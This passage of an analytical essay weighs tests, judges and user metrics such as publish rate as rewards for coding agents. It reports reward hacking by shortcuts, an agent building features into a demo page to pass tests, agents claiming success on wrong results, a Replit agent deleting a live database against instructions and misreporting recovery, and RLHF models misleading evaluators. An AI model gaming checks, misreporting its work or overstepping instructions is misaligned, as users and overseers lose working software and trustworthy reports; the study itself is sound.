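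Zhang and colleagues added tests that exposed a quarter of the wrong repairs that had been passing, but scores on the two benchmarks showed no detectable change. This is only weak evidence that training on imperfect tests is harmless, because the other three quarters still earned a reward. The benchmarks also grade by tests taken from pull requests, so they may well accept the same kinds of wrong repair. If they do, a model that stopped producing them would score little higher.

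### A perfect score and no library

A test can also be accurate about everything it checks and still not cover what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub Copilot's command-line agent a working data table written for React and asked for an equivalent in Angular, a different system for building web pages. They wanted a library, meaning code that other programmers can install in their own projects. The original table passed all 222 of their tests. A library does nothing visible by itself, so the tests operated a demonstration page that was supposed to use it.

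In six runs, the agent had no access to the tests and produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs, it could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read them. It ran the tests in eleven of these runs, and all eleven scored 221 or 222.

In seven of those eleven runs, part of the library was missing or did nothing. The agent had written functions such as sorting and column resizing straight into the demonstration page. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the library and rerunning the tests. In one run with a perfect score, all 29 resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled. In another, where the page used the library, the same change broke 12 of the 29. One run scored 221 with no library, although the agent's closing message described one.

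In six of the twelve runs, the agent's instructions said to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The library was in use in all three of those runs with Claude Opus 4.7, but with GPT-5.5 the warning failed in both of the runs where the agent ran the tests.

The study covered one task and two models, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is. Neither model was being trained on these tests, so the study shows how an agent uses a check it can see but gives no direct evidence of what a reward would do. It also shows that the failure can harm some customers and not others. The demonstration page would satisfy the bicycle shop's owner, who wanted a working page, but it leaves the programmer who asked for a library with nothing to install.

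Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, often reject code that passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of those, so METR treated 68% as a full score. Even after this adjustment, approval of the AI-written changes was 24 percentage points below the automated score, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

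Some of the changes in that half failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but the maintainers rejected others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The agents also had a single attempt with no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting would remove many of the faults. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so the size of the gap has probably changed, but some gap remains. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six current models on tasks from the everyday work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead the group's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it sets for employees.

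### When the higher score belongs to the worse model

The Qwen team ran into Goodhart's law during its own training. A model can sometimes pass the tests by a shortcut instead of solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Across three versions of SWE-bench, a model trained in the ordinary way passed by a shortcut in 28.57% of its runs and passed without one in another 40.22%.

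The team then added a monitor that reads the full record of each attempt during training and lowers the reward if it finds a shortcut. Passes by shortcut fell to 0.56% of runs, and clean passes rose to 60.53%. The total pass rate was 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. Selecting by test score alone would therefore have favored the model trained without the monitor, which solved a third fewer problems without shortcuts, much as selecting by publish rate favored agent B.

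The training records also look like extremal Goodhart. Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while clean passes fell sharply.

The true rate is probably a little higher than 0.56%, because the monitor that lowers the reward for shortcuts also counts them, and it records any shortcut it does not recognise as a clean pass. The team tries to limit this undercounting by having another agent regularly review samples of recent attempts and add any new kinds of shortcut to the monitor's list.

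### The reply: build better verifiers

People who want to reward correctness can accept all of this evidence and answer that the faults it describes can be repaired. Anyone can rerun a faulty test, argue about it and correct it. In one of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues repaired, adding a single missing sentence to the description raised the model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. A company has no comparable way to repair its record of publishing decisions, because it cannot go back to the owners of a million past projects, show them faults like the shop's double bookings, and ask again whether to publish.

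The most fully developed example of a better verifier is for web pages, which are also most of what app builders make. Tests taken from pull requests are little help for these, because code can run without errors and still produce a page with a broken animation or a button that does nothing. The Qwen team began with a static judge, a language model that scores a page from its source code and screenshots against a checklist of about 26 items, covering areas such as functions, content and appearance.

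The static judge was good at ranking models. Its ordering of eight models correlated with the human ordering at between 0.81 and 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was much worse at individual comparisons, agreeing with people in only 34% to 41% of about 15,700 head-to-head contests, although ties may explain part of that. A company could still use the judge to choose between finished models, because errors on single pages average out. Those errors matter more in training, because each page is rewarded separately.

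When the team used static judges as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model wrote longer and longer code. The judges had to infer from the source whether a menu opened or a form rejected a bad address. Extra code provided more apparent evidence that each checklist item was present, so it raised the score whether or not it improved the page, and training made it more common.

The team's replacement, the interactive judge, operates the page in a live browser, in three stages:

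1. A planning model receives the checklist and a description of the page's structure, and writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button, filling in a form or scrolling.
2. A program carries out the actions in order and records what happens, including screen recordings, changes to the page and error messages.
3. A judging model looks at frames from the recording, together with the source code, and marks the page against the checklist.

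A human tester would decide each step after seeing the result of the last. The Qwen team chose to plan all the steps at once because an agent that looks and decides at every step is expensive to run and its mistakes compound. But the plan cannot adapt. If an unexpected window covers the booking form, the remaining clicks may not reach it.

With the interactive judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the model reached higher test scores than with either of the static judges the team tried. In a separate experiment, the team had a partly trained model write four versions of each page, then fine-tuned it on the versions the interactive judge selected. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation and from 1509 to 1545 on the team's automated benchmark. The human evaluation is the better evidence because the judge that selected the pages had no part in it. But the published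 comparison is with the model before fine-tuning, and a static judge might have produced some of the same gain by throwing out the worst pages.

For the booking site, the interactive judge would improve on the owner's single test appointment. It could book a slot, reload the page, and try to book the same slot again. It would still miss the original fault if the site failed only when two requests arrived together, because one browser working through a list never sends two requests at once. A programmer who thought of this case could write a test for it in a few lines.

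### What better checking costs

Another way to improve verification is to pay experts to do that thinking. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark to test whether a maintainer would accept the change, the question METR had asked. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined what was acceptable in their own projects, and each task took 40 hours of work. Cognition reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission that fails any criterion marked as a blocker scores zero, so good results on other criteria can't average out a serious failure. If "never sell the same slot twice" were a blocker, software that sold a slot twice would score zero, however attractive its design.

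At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in that version took about 6,000 hours. One of Zhang and colleagues' training sets has 512 tasks, which would take one person roughly ten years at the same rate. *The Verification Horizon* treats this as a general problem. A verifier should be practical to use at scale, close to what people want, and hard to exploit, and most existing methods meet only two of these criteria. Expert review is too slow, tests cover only a small part of what people want, and a model learns to exploit a language model judge as it improves during training. The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models get stronger, and that developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier alongside the agent. The reply to the objection therefore commits a company to paying for permanent maintenance work, whereas it gets its publish rate for free.

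All of these verifiers also need some statement of what the software should do. The pull request supplies one for a fix to an open-source project, but nobody writes one for a bicycle shop's booking site. For long, open-ended tasks, the Qwen team tried an agent that inspects the finished code over several rounds and compares it with the request. Training on the examples this agent selected gave better results than training on the same amount of randomly chosen data. An evaluator like that could infer that a booking site should not sell a slot twice, because that is true of all bookings, but not that this shop needs three hours for a repair. It would give a perfect score to an otherwise faultless site with one-hour slots, which the owner could not use.

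## The case for using commercial signals as a check and not as a reward

In a middle approach, a company uses what people like the bicycle shop's owner know, such as that one-hour slots are too short, without training on it. The company trains its agent on tests and expert judgment, then checks whether users publish, return and pay, and uses the results only to accept or reject the finished version. Microsoft came close to this with Copilot, where it reserved data on users' behaviour for the A/B tests.

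### What a company gains by holding a measure back

Suppose that one in ten of a company's training ideas produces a good agent, and that a test passes 90% of good agents and fails 90% of bad ones. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses these numbers in a post about detecting AI systems with harmful goals, but the arithmetic applies to any hidden fault. Of 100 agents, 9 of the 10 good ones pass, and so do 9 of the 90 bad ones. If the company keeps the test out of training, discards any agent that fails it and then tries another idea, the agent it accepts has a 50% chance of being good.

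Now suppose the company makes passing the test part of the reward, and that a bad agent needs only a small change to pass. Training will probably make that change, since it is easier than making the agent good. Every agent then passes, and the chance that one is good falls back to about 10%. The post acknowledges that the 10% is a guess about how training behaves, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions. It compares the two methods to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate a sentence. Stopping strangers to ask them works, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation will attract people who don't speak French and use a chatbot.

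Trying more ideas does not raise the 50%. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) makes the same point about code, where a model that keeps generating solutions until one passes imperfect tests reaches a ceiling that depends on how many wrong solutions also pass. The method is also expensive, because only 18 of the 100 agents pass and the company has to train five or six for each one it accepts.

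The check also depends on good agents passing far more often than bad ones. If only one idea in a hundred produces a good agent, and a good agent is only twice as likely to pass as a bad one, an agent that passes has about a 2% chance of being good. The check may not help with the double-booking fault, since users may publish apps with hidden failures as readily as working ones. Keeping publish rate out of the reward preserves its usefulness for detecting visible faults and unmet wishes, but doesn't make it useful for detecting anything else.

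*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, argues against treating measures for training and measures for checking as if they had nothing in common. Almost any training objective already correlates somewhat with what the developer wants. Some proxies are more useful in training and others when held back for checking, and the ones held back determine how well anyone can measure the result. That seems right for coding agents. The engineers' specific complaints improved the Qwen team's model, while a company loses less by keeping a signal as coarse as publish rate out of training.

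### Fifteen versions of a chat model

The best-documented case comes from social chat. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted people to use the characters more, so user behaviour was the goal itself and not a proxy for correctness. The case can show whether testing a model on real users catches a reward that has gone wrong, but not whether users would catch faulty code.

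Each version went through roughly the same cycle. Annotators compared pairs of replies and chose the more engaging one, and a preference model learned to predict their choices. Meta then generated several replies to recent prompts, kept the best one if its score was high enough, and fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters on the results. Next, Meta trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the preference model as the main source of reward. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta also ran a seven-day A/B test of each new version, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one.

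The tests measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the share of days on which a user engages with the characters, averaged over everyone in the group. Depth is the total amount of engagement per user, averaged only over those who engaged. Depth means little without breadth, because a version that drives away casual users can raise depth even if nobody uses it more.

Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions after launch improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The win rates below are the share of prompts on which the preference model rated the new version's reply above the previous version's, so 50% means no change.

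| Version | Win rate, users' conversations | Win rate, internal conversations | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
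| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Seven out of eight is a slight overstatement. The estimate for version 8's breadth was slightly negative, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had gains on both measures that were too large to explain by chance.

Version 12 is the most useful result for the middle view. Judged by the reward model on users' conversations, it was Meta's biggest improvement, with a win rate of 70.7%. But real users engaged no more often than before, and those who did engage did so 2.9% less. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the model into a region where the preference model's scores were unreliable.

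Among the other seven versions, a higher win rate mostly went with a larger gain in breadth, up to 8.8% at a win rate of 68.1%. The gain disappeared at 70.7%. This looks like extremal Goodhart, but only one version is beyond the turning point, and Meta made other changes between versions, such as adding image generation.

Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. Nie and colleagues say that versions 13 to 15 stayed below that threshold, but they report 68.1% for version 14, which did very well. The gap between the two win rates may be a better warning sign, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version. However, one failure is not enough to establish either rule.

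The reward also quickly became less accurate. A preference model trained on data up to late September 2024 picked the annotators' preferred reply 72.5% of the time in its newest batch but only 57.2% of the time in the next one, where guessing would give 50%. *The Verification Horizon* recommends rebuilding verifiers, and a measure kept out of training can show when a verifier needs it.

### Why Meta kept predicted user reactions out of the reward

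Another possible reward came from small models that Meta trained to predict what a user would do after a reply, such as continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. In a small study, these two predictions agreed well with the preference model. Nie and colleagues nevertheless judged such models unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning because of four biases.

One problem is that users tended to save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. A coding agent trained with that reward would learn not to ask the shop owner how long a repair takes.

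Thumbs-up reactions also cluster at the end of a conversation, when people thank each other and say good night, so the predictor rewarded flattery. OpenAI had already seen this problem in ChatGPT.

The remaining two biases let a model score well without judging the reply. The ratio of positive to negative reactions varied between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict the reaction from the kind of conversation and ignore the quality of the reply. The model also relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed before the reply. An app builder could encounter both biases. Its users may publish personal pages more often than booking systems, whatever the agent does, and someone who was pleased with the calendar may also be pleased with the next change.

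An A/B test largely avoids three of these biases, which is a good reason to prefer using the same signal as a check rather than as a reward. Randomization gives both groups a similar mix of conversations and starting moods. The test also compares users' behaviour over a whole week, so a clarifying question gets credit if it leads to a better answer later. The test doesn't avoid the bias toward flattery, because a flattering version wins if users like it.

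Meta ended up using predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only as extra scores when ranking replies for the fine-tuning data. Users still influenced the model in other ways. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the preference model's input so that it could not reward them. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model being trained imitated the style of the conversations in its prompts.

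### The lower scores in mathematics and coding

Version 7 did worse than Meta's Llama 3 70B on several standard tests. It scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 68.0% for Llama. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, it scored 66.6% compared with Llama's 86.0%. The gap was much smaller on HumanEval, another coding test, where Version 7 scored 77.4% and Llama scored 80.5%.

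Engagement signals from the live product cannot be the main cause of the lower scores, because Meta released version 7 on 22 July 2024, a week before the public launch. At that point it had tried its models on only small groups of outside users. Turning Llama into a chat character could lower the scores whatever the source of the data.

The later versions also do not settle how production signals affected the model's coding. From version 8 to version 14, when data from the live product entered training, the MATH score rose from 55.4% to 58.7% while MBPP fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. However, MBPP had already fallen that low once before the launch, in version 5. Meta would have had to train a second copy without the production signals to isolate their effect, and the report describes no such comparison.

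### Floors and vetoes

A company can turn the middle view into a rule with guardrail metrics. If *C* is an agent's correctness and *P* its publish rate, the rule is to

maximise *C*, among agents with *P* ≥ *p*₀,

where *p*₀ is a floor that the company sets in advance. Mathematicians call this a constrained objective. It differs from adding the two measures together, because in a sum a large gain on one can pay for a loss on the other.

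In the earlier example, 60% of agent A's apps work and its publish rate is 36.5%, while agent B's figures are 55% and 45.5%. If the company scores the agents by adding the two percentages, B wins by 100.5 to 96.5. If it maximises publish rate but requires at least 58% of apps to work, A wins. To apply that minimum, somebody has to measure how many apps work, perhaps by having engineers test a random sample.

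The same two agents show a problem with the middle view's proposed floor on publish rate. Suppose the company already runs B and accepts a new version only if publish rate drops by no more than one point. A misses the floor by eight points, so the company keeps B, even though A's users would put more working apps online. A veto based on a commercial metric can thus keep an agent in use when its hidden failures inflate that metric. The company would do better to investigate a failed guardrail than to reject the new version automatically, and an audit of the apps B's users had published would explain the gap.

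The company must also decide what counts as evidence that a guardrail has held. A test that finds no significant drop may have been too small to detect one. A non-inferiority test is stricter because the company sets a margin, such as one percentage point, and accepts the new version only if the data rule out a larger drop. But if the data put the change between −0.7 and −0.1 points, the version passes despite being worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends also testing for deterioration, to guard against a margin that is too wide.

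A company comparing several candidates can also reject them all and keep the current version. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) assesses selection rules by how often the candidate they pick breaches the guardrail, with a target of 5%. It counts only the runs in which a rule picked a candidate, so a rule can't look safe just because it rarely picks one.

### The best of sixteen

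Choosing agents by publish rate also optimizes publish rate, so Goodhart's law still applies when publish rate is kept out of the reward. How much selection achieves, and how much it distorts, depends on how strongly publish rate correlates with true quality among the candidates.

Suppose a company trains 16 agents and releases the one with the highest publish rate. Assume that publish rate and quality both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) across agents, with a correlation of 0.3. On average, the highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The expected gain in quality is therefore

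0.3 × 1.77 ≈ 0.53 standard deviations.

A company that could see quality directly would gain 1.77. The candidate with the highest publish rate has roughly a 29% chance of being worse than an average candidate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for regressional Goodhart, in which a signal is quality plus independent noise. Under that formula, the share of a lead that reflects quality is the square of the correlation between the signal and quality. A correlation of 0.3 makes that share 9%, so if the winner scores ten points above average, about 0.9 of those points reflect quality.

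So selection is weak, but under these assumptions it does no harm on average. The expected gain rises slowly with more candidates, from 0.53 to 0.60 with 27 and to about 0.97 with 1,000. The assumptions can fail, however. The same 2022 paper found that true quality did not always keep rising with the proxy, which simple noise of this kind cannot explain. If the correlation is −0.3, the company loses an expected 0.53 standard deviations by choosing the winner. The correlation could be negative if the candidates differed mainly in how well their failures were hidden, as A and B do.

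Companies already select among dozens of candidates by user votes. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck could affect a score, they submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models landed between them. Picking the higher score would have made the model look better than it was, without making it any worse, so a company needs to measure its winner again on new users.

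### When selecting becomes training

Selecting agents usually conveys much less information than training them does, so it puts little pressure on an agent. Picking one of 16 agents conveys at most four bits, because four yes-or-no answers can identify any one of them. Accepting or rejecting a version conveys at most one bit. Meta ran eight A/B tests of new versions after launch, so those decisions conveyed at most eight bits. Tests of its methods added a few more, including one in which a different reinforcement learning algorithm raised breadth by 1.52%.

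Repeating the selection adds to the pressure. If each new round's 16 agents are variations on the last winner and differ from each other as much as the first 16 did, ten rounds will raise publish rate by almost 18 standard deviations. The correlation of 0.3 described ordinary agents, and nobody would know whether it still held for agents so different from them. The company would then be running an evolutionary algorithm with publish rate as its reward, and the risks would be much the same as in training.

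Studies of reused benchmarks seem more reassuring. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recounts that after years of work on ImageNet, a standard set of images, models ranked very similarly on new images. Public and private rankings in Kaggle's data-science contests also agreed well. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best training settings and found that optimizing the validation score did no harm in about 60% of runs.

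But these studies compare a score with the same kind of score on new data. They suggest that gains from repeated selection rarely come only from overfitting to the test, which is a minor worry anyway when each A/B test can use new users. They do not address whether the score measures the right thing. A new group of shop owners who can't see the double-booking fault will make the same mistake as the last group.

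Reuse also becomes riskier when a company watches many metrics at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) proves that the test size needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the number of models tried if the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root if there are enough criteria. Going from 100 models to 10,000 doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by ten. In simulated attacks on four language-model benchmarks, feedback on several criteria produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when only the overall score was visible. The attacker made thousands of submissions, and the paper leaves open how often ordinary development runs into the problem. A product team that accepts a version because it improved any one of acceptance, retention, publishing or payment has similar opportunities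 to pick a false winner.

Selection becomes training most directly when the company fine-tunes a model on individual outputs it has selected. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this with two small language models. In one task, a model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 products, 20 simulated customers voted on each pair, and El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the winning pitches. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for a Qwen model and from 2.28% to 2.41% for a Llama model. Across sales, election messages and social media posts, harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, but disinformation in the Llama model's social media posts fell.

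The rates for sales were low, and the customers were language models. Still, choosing the better of two outputs, which is about the mildest selection possible, was enough to change how the models behaved. Meta's use of predicted thumbs-up reactions to rank replies works the same way, although the preference model has most of the influence there.

A check can also become a reward without any update to a model's weights. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that propose and program changes to a recommender system, the software that chooses what users see next. Each change goes through an A/B test, where a guardrail can veto it, and the verdict then serves as the reward signal for the next round of proposals. The guardrail still blocks bad changes, but the agents also learn from its decisions which changes pass.

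Coding companies have a practical reason to move in this direction. *REAP* (2026) points out that an A/B test of a coding agent takes weeks, uses engineers' time and may give users a worse product in the meantime. It instead turns real requests, in the users' exact words, into automated tests for both evaluation and reinforcement learning. A company that trained on those tests would need to hold back a separate set as an independent check, and REAP's regular collection of new tasks could supply one.

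## Whether users can tell that the software works when they publish or pay

Publish rate is a good guide to correctness only if users find most hidden failures before they publish or pay. Whether they find them depends on what it takes to reveal a fault and who is looking for it.

### Potemkin interfaces

Most of Replit's users cannot read the code its agent writes, so the company has had to study faults that they miss. It uses the term "Potemkin interface" for a feature that looks functional but doesn't work. *The Three Pillars of Autonomy* (Catasta, 2025), a talk about Replit's agent, calls these features "painted doors". Some are buttons with no code behind them, and others are screens of invented data where the user expects records from a database. Agents also leave parts of the back end unfinished, where no user would see them.

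In Replit's internal evaluations, more than 30% of individual features were broken when the agent first connected them, and almost every app had at least one broken feature. The two figures fit together. If each feature has a 30% chance of being broken, independently of the others, an app with ten features contains at least one broken feature with probability

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%.

In the talk, Catasta gives no sample size and does not explain how Replit decided that a feature was broken. Catasta blames the broken features on the "laziness of frontier models", which leave work unfinished and report it as complete, and on the lack of any feedback that would contradict those reports.

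Replit at first relied on users for that feedback, expecting them to click through the app and report what was wrong, but soon found that they did not want to spend their time testing. Users don't try every button and field, and according to Catasta they are shocked when they later find a painted door, a feature that looks functional but isn't. This is a vendor's impression, offered while presenting an automated alternative, but a company has little reason to exaggerate how often its own product builds broken features.

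Replit's agent now tests its own work. When the main agent decides that something needs checking, it starts a second agent with only the information needed for the test. The testing agent writes a script for Playwright, a tool that controls a web browser from code, to click buttons and fill in forms. It also reads the app's logs, inspects the database and calls the server directly. It uses screenshots only if these methods fail. The main agent receives only the final observation, because mixing browser actions with its programming disrupted its work.

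For a to-do list, such a script could add a task, reload the page and check that the task is still there. The reload would catch a list that exists only on the screen. Replit can also rerun the script after later changes to catch old features that a new request has broken.

Catasta reports that this method is roughly ten times cheaper and faster than having a model operate the app through screenshots, although Replit's launch announcement claimed only a threefold gain in speed. Users pay for the tests as part of their usage, and Replit's help page *App Testing* argues that the tests often save them money by avoiding later repairs. The talk does not give the share of features still broken after testing. Even if testing led to 80% of the broken features being fixed, 6% of all features would remain broken, and an app with ten features would have a 46% chance of containing at least one.

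Publish rate could become less informative about correctness as the agent gets better at testing its own software. If the agent runs a script that clicks every button, it can fix the faults that a user could have found by clicking. The remaining faults are more likely to be ones that the script doesn't test for and the user wouldn't think to look for.

These figures do not measure the failure rate of published apps. The 30% describes features before the user has asked for any repairs, and only about 5% of the apps that Replit's agent made in an early six-month period were running in production. The owners of those few may have tested them unusually well, or may simply have liked how they looked.

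### What a user would have to try

In January 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab published a study of faults in more than 15 apps that its researchers had built with Claude, Cline, Cursor, v0 and Replit. The researchers added features one prompt at a time, as an ordinary user would, and recorded everything that went wrong, from small display errors to crashes. They sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

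Some of these patterns affect what the user sees, such as a layout that does not match the request or a list that loses its order. Agents also got business rules wrong, mishandled databases, failed to connect to outside services, left security holes and suppressed errors instead of reporting them. As projects grew, they duplicated code and lost track of which parts a change affected.

Suppressed errors most undermine a user's ability to judge whether the software works. In one journal app, the agent needed an access key for a service that writes summaries, and it inserted a placeholder instead of asking for a real key. Every request failed, and the user saw a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". In another example, when a summary failed, the message "Generating…" stayed on the screen while the error went to a developer console that the user would never open. The user can at least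 complain about the stuck message, whereas the stock sentence looks like a real summary, especially when it matches the user's day.

DAPLab does not report how common each pattern was, and researchers who deliberately test an app's main features will find more faults than most owners do. The tools also date from November 2025. A later study from the same lab, *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026), had a stricter design and newer tools. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable each build the same four apps from identical prompts. Each app went through four stages: a first version, an added feature, a reorganisation of the code and a changed feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected before generating anything and checked each version by hand. They found 23 distinct failures, with at least one in every app and at least one from every system.

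One of the apps was a scheduler for workshop speakers, with a rule that nobody could occupy more than one slot. A later prompt allowed several speakers to share a slot. All three systems then dropped the original rule, so the same person could appear in two slots. A user who tested the new feature would have seen it work, and would have discovered that the original rule was gone only by testing it again.

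The table arranges faults from these sources, with the bicycle shop's added, by how much a user would have to do to notice them.

| Fault | Source | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar appears as one long column | DAPLab | Looking at the preview |
| A button does nothing | Catasta | Clicking it |
| Saved favourites point to the wrong pictures | Vir and colleagues | Reloading the page |
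| A discount applies to single items instead of the whole order | DAPLab | Checking the arithmetic |
| A discount code fails if the cart holds a limited-edition item | Vir and colleagues | Trying that combination |
| A speaker can occupy two slots | Vir and colleagues | Trying to break an old rule |
| Ordinary users see an administrator's data | DAPLab | Signing in as someone else |
| Two customers can book the same slot | The bicycle shop | Two requests at the same moment |

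Finding these faults rarely requires reading code. Vir and colleagues found theirs by using the apps and checking them against a list of expectations. The shop owner has expectations too, but has not written them down and will naturally test whatever the agent has just built. The owner can therefore miss a fault that the right clicks in the preview would reveal.

Other faults don't show up in the preview. The bicycle shop's site has no customers until the owner publishes it, so two customers' bookings cannot conflict before then. A slow database query may be harmless with the five bookings the owner made up but a serious problem with five thousand real ones. By the time such faults appear, the company has counted the project as published, and the owner may well have paid for a custom domain.

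Simultaneous use is a realistic case. *SWE-WebDevBench*, a benchmark for app-building platforms, reports scores as low as 6% for handling it. The paper cautions that its results describe a small sample, and a low score on a demanding test does not mean that 94% of small shops would run into trouble.

If the weakness of publish rate is that users miss faults, one remedy is to help them find more. FlowCheck is a tool for doing this. A user clicks on parts of the running app to state what should happen, and the tool turns that into a rule and checks the code against it without running the app. One of the paper's examples is

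P(w(cartCount) | A(addCharger)) = 1,

which means that whenever the user clicks the button to add a charger, the app must write a new value to the cart's item count. A probability of 0 would mean that it must never do so. Despite the notation, the tool does not estimate any probabilities. It looks for a path through the code that breaks the rule.

FlowCheck caught all 30 faults that the researchers had planted in four apps and raised no false alarms. The best language model they tried, Claude with its best prompt, caught 26. FlowCheck's perfect score is less impressive because the planted faults violated rules that the tool could express. It could fully express and check 11 of the 23 failures that arose naturally. It also cannot detect race conditions, which are faults that depend on the exact timing of two events, such as double booking. A well-informed owner with a good tool would still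 need someone to test the running site for these faults.

### Users who read code and users who do not

A programmer can also find faults by reading the code or writing tests for it. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) reports a survey of 162 people who build software by prompting, divided equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked AI-generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never checked it were non-developers. When something went wrong, the less experienced groups relied more on prompting again and less on debugging by hand.

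The three groups had broadly similar opinions of the code's quality, including its weaknesses, so the non-developers knew that the code might be faulty but were less able to find out whether it was. A warning label would therefore do little for the bicycle shop's owner. The answers are self-reported, and professionals may overstate how careful they are because their profession expects them to check code. Even so, more than half of the professionals said they do not always check.

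*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, forum discussions and similar sources, found that people often skipped testing or left quality control to the AI. Having a separate agent test the software with browser access may work well, but asking the agent that wrote the code whether it works is much riskier.

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, gave a coding agent 20 tasks in the business software of an invented company, such as filling two orders for chairs within a budget. The agent used either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 and worked by writing and running its own code. A separate program compared the company's database with the correct result. On easy tasks, the agent with Claude scored above 80%. On hard ones, it broke rules and missed constraints, yet it "almost always reported success" whether the result was right or wrong.

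In one task, the company's policy allowed purchases only from American suppliers. The database recorded each supplier's country, but the agent selected suppliers whose names contained words such as "American" or "Northern". The code ran without errors. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that agents are overconfident because they get an error message when their code is malformed but not when it violates a policy. They give no rate for false reports, and operating business software is different from building an app. But an agent building a booking site gets the same kind of feedback, since code that accepts two bookings for one slot also runs without errors.

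Agents can also give false reports about damage they have done. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin, who was building an app on Replit, reported that its agent had deleted his live database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he restored it himself. One widely publicised incident does not show how often this happens, but it does show that a user who cannot inspect a database may have to rely on the agent that damaged it to report what happened.

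### How well programmers judge code

Programmers should be better than shop owners at noticing bad code, so experiments with programmers are a useful comparison. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether programmers can still notice bad code when the model that wrote it was trained on human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

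The researchers used a small coding model and difficult programming problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, and problems had 34 tests on average. The researchers did not have enough human ratings to train a reward model, so they based the reward on a pilot study in which people had mostly judged programs by writing two or three simple tests. The model earned a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts people later gave, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

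Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering then judged programs the model wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict. The share of programs they approved rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, although the programs were hardly more likely to be correct. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the share they approved rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

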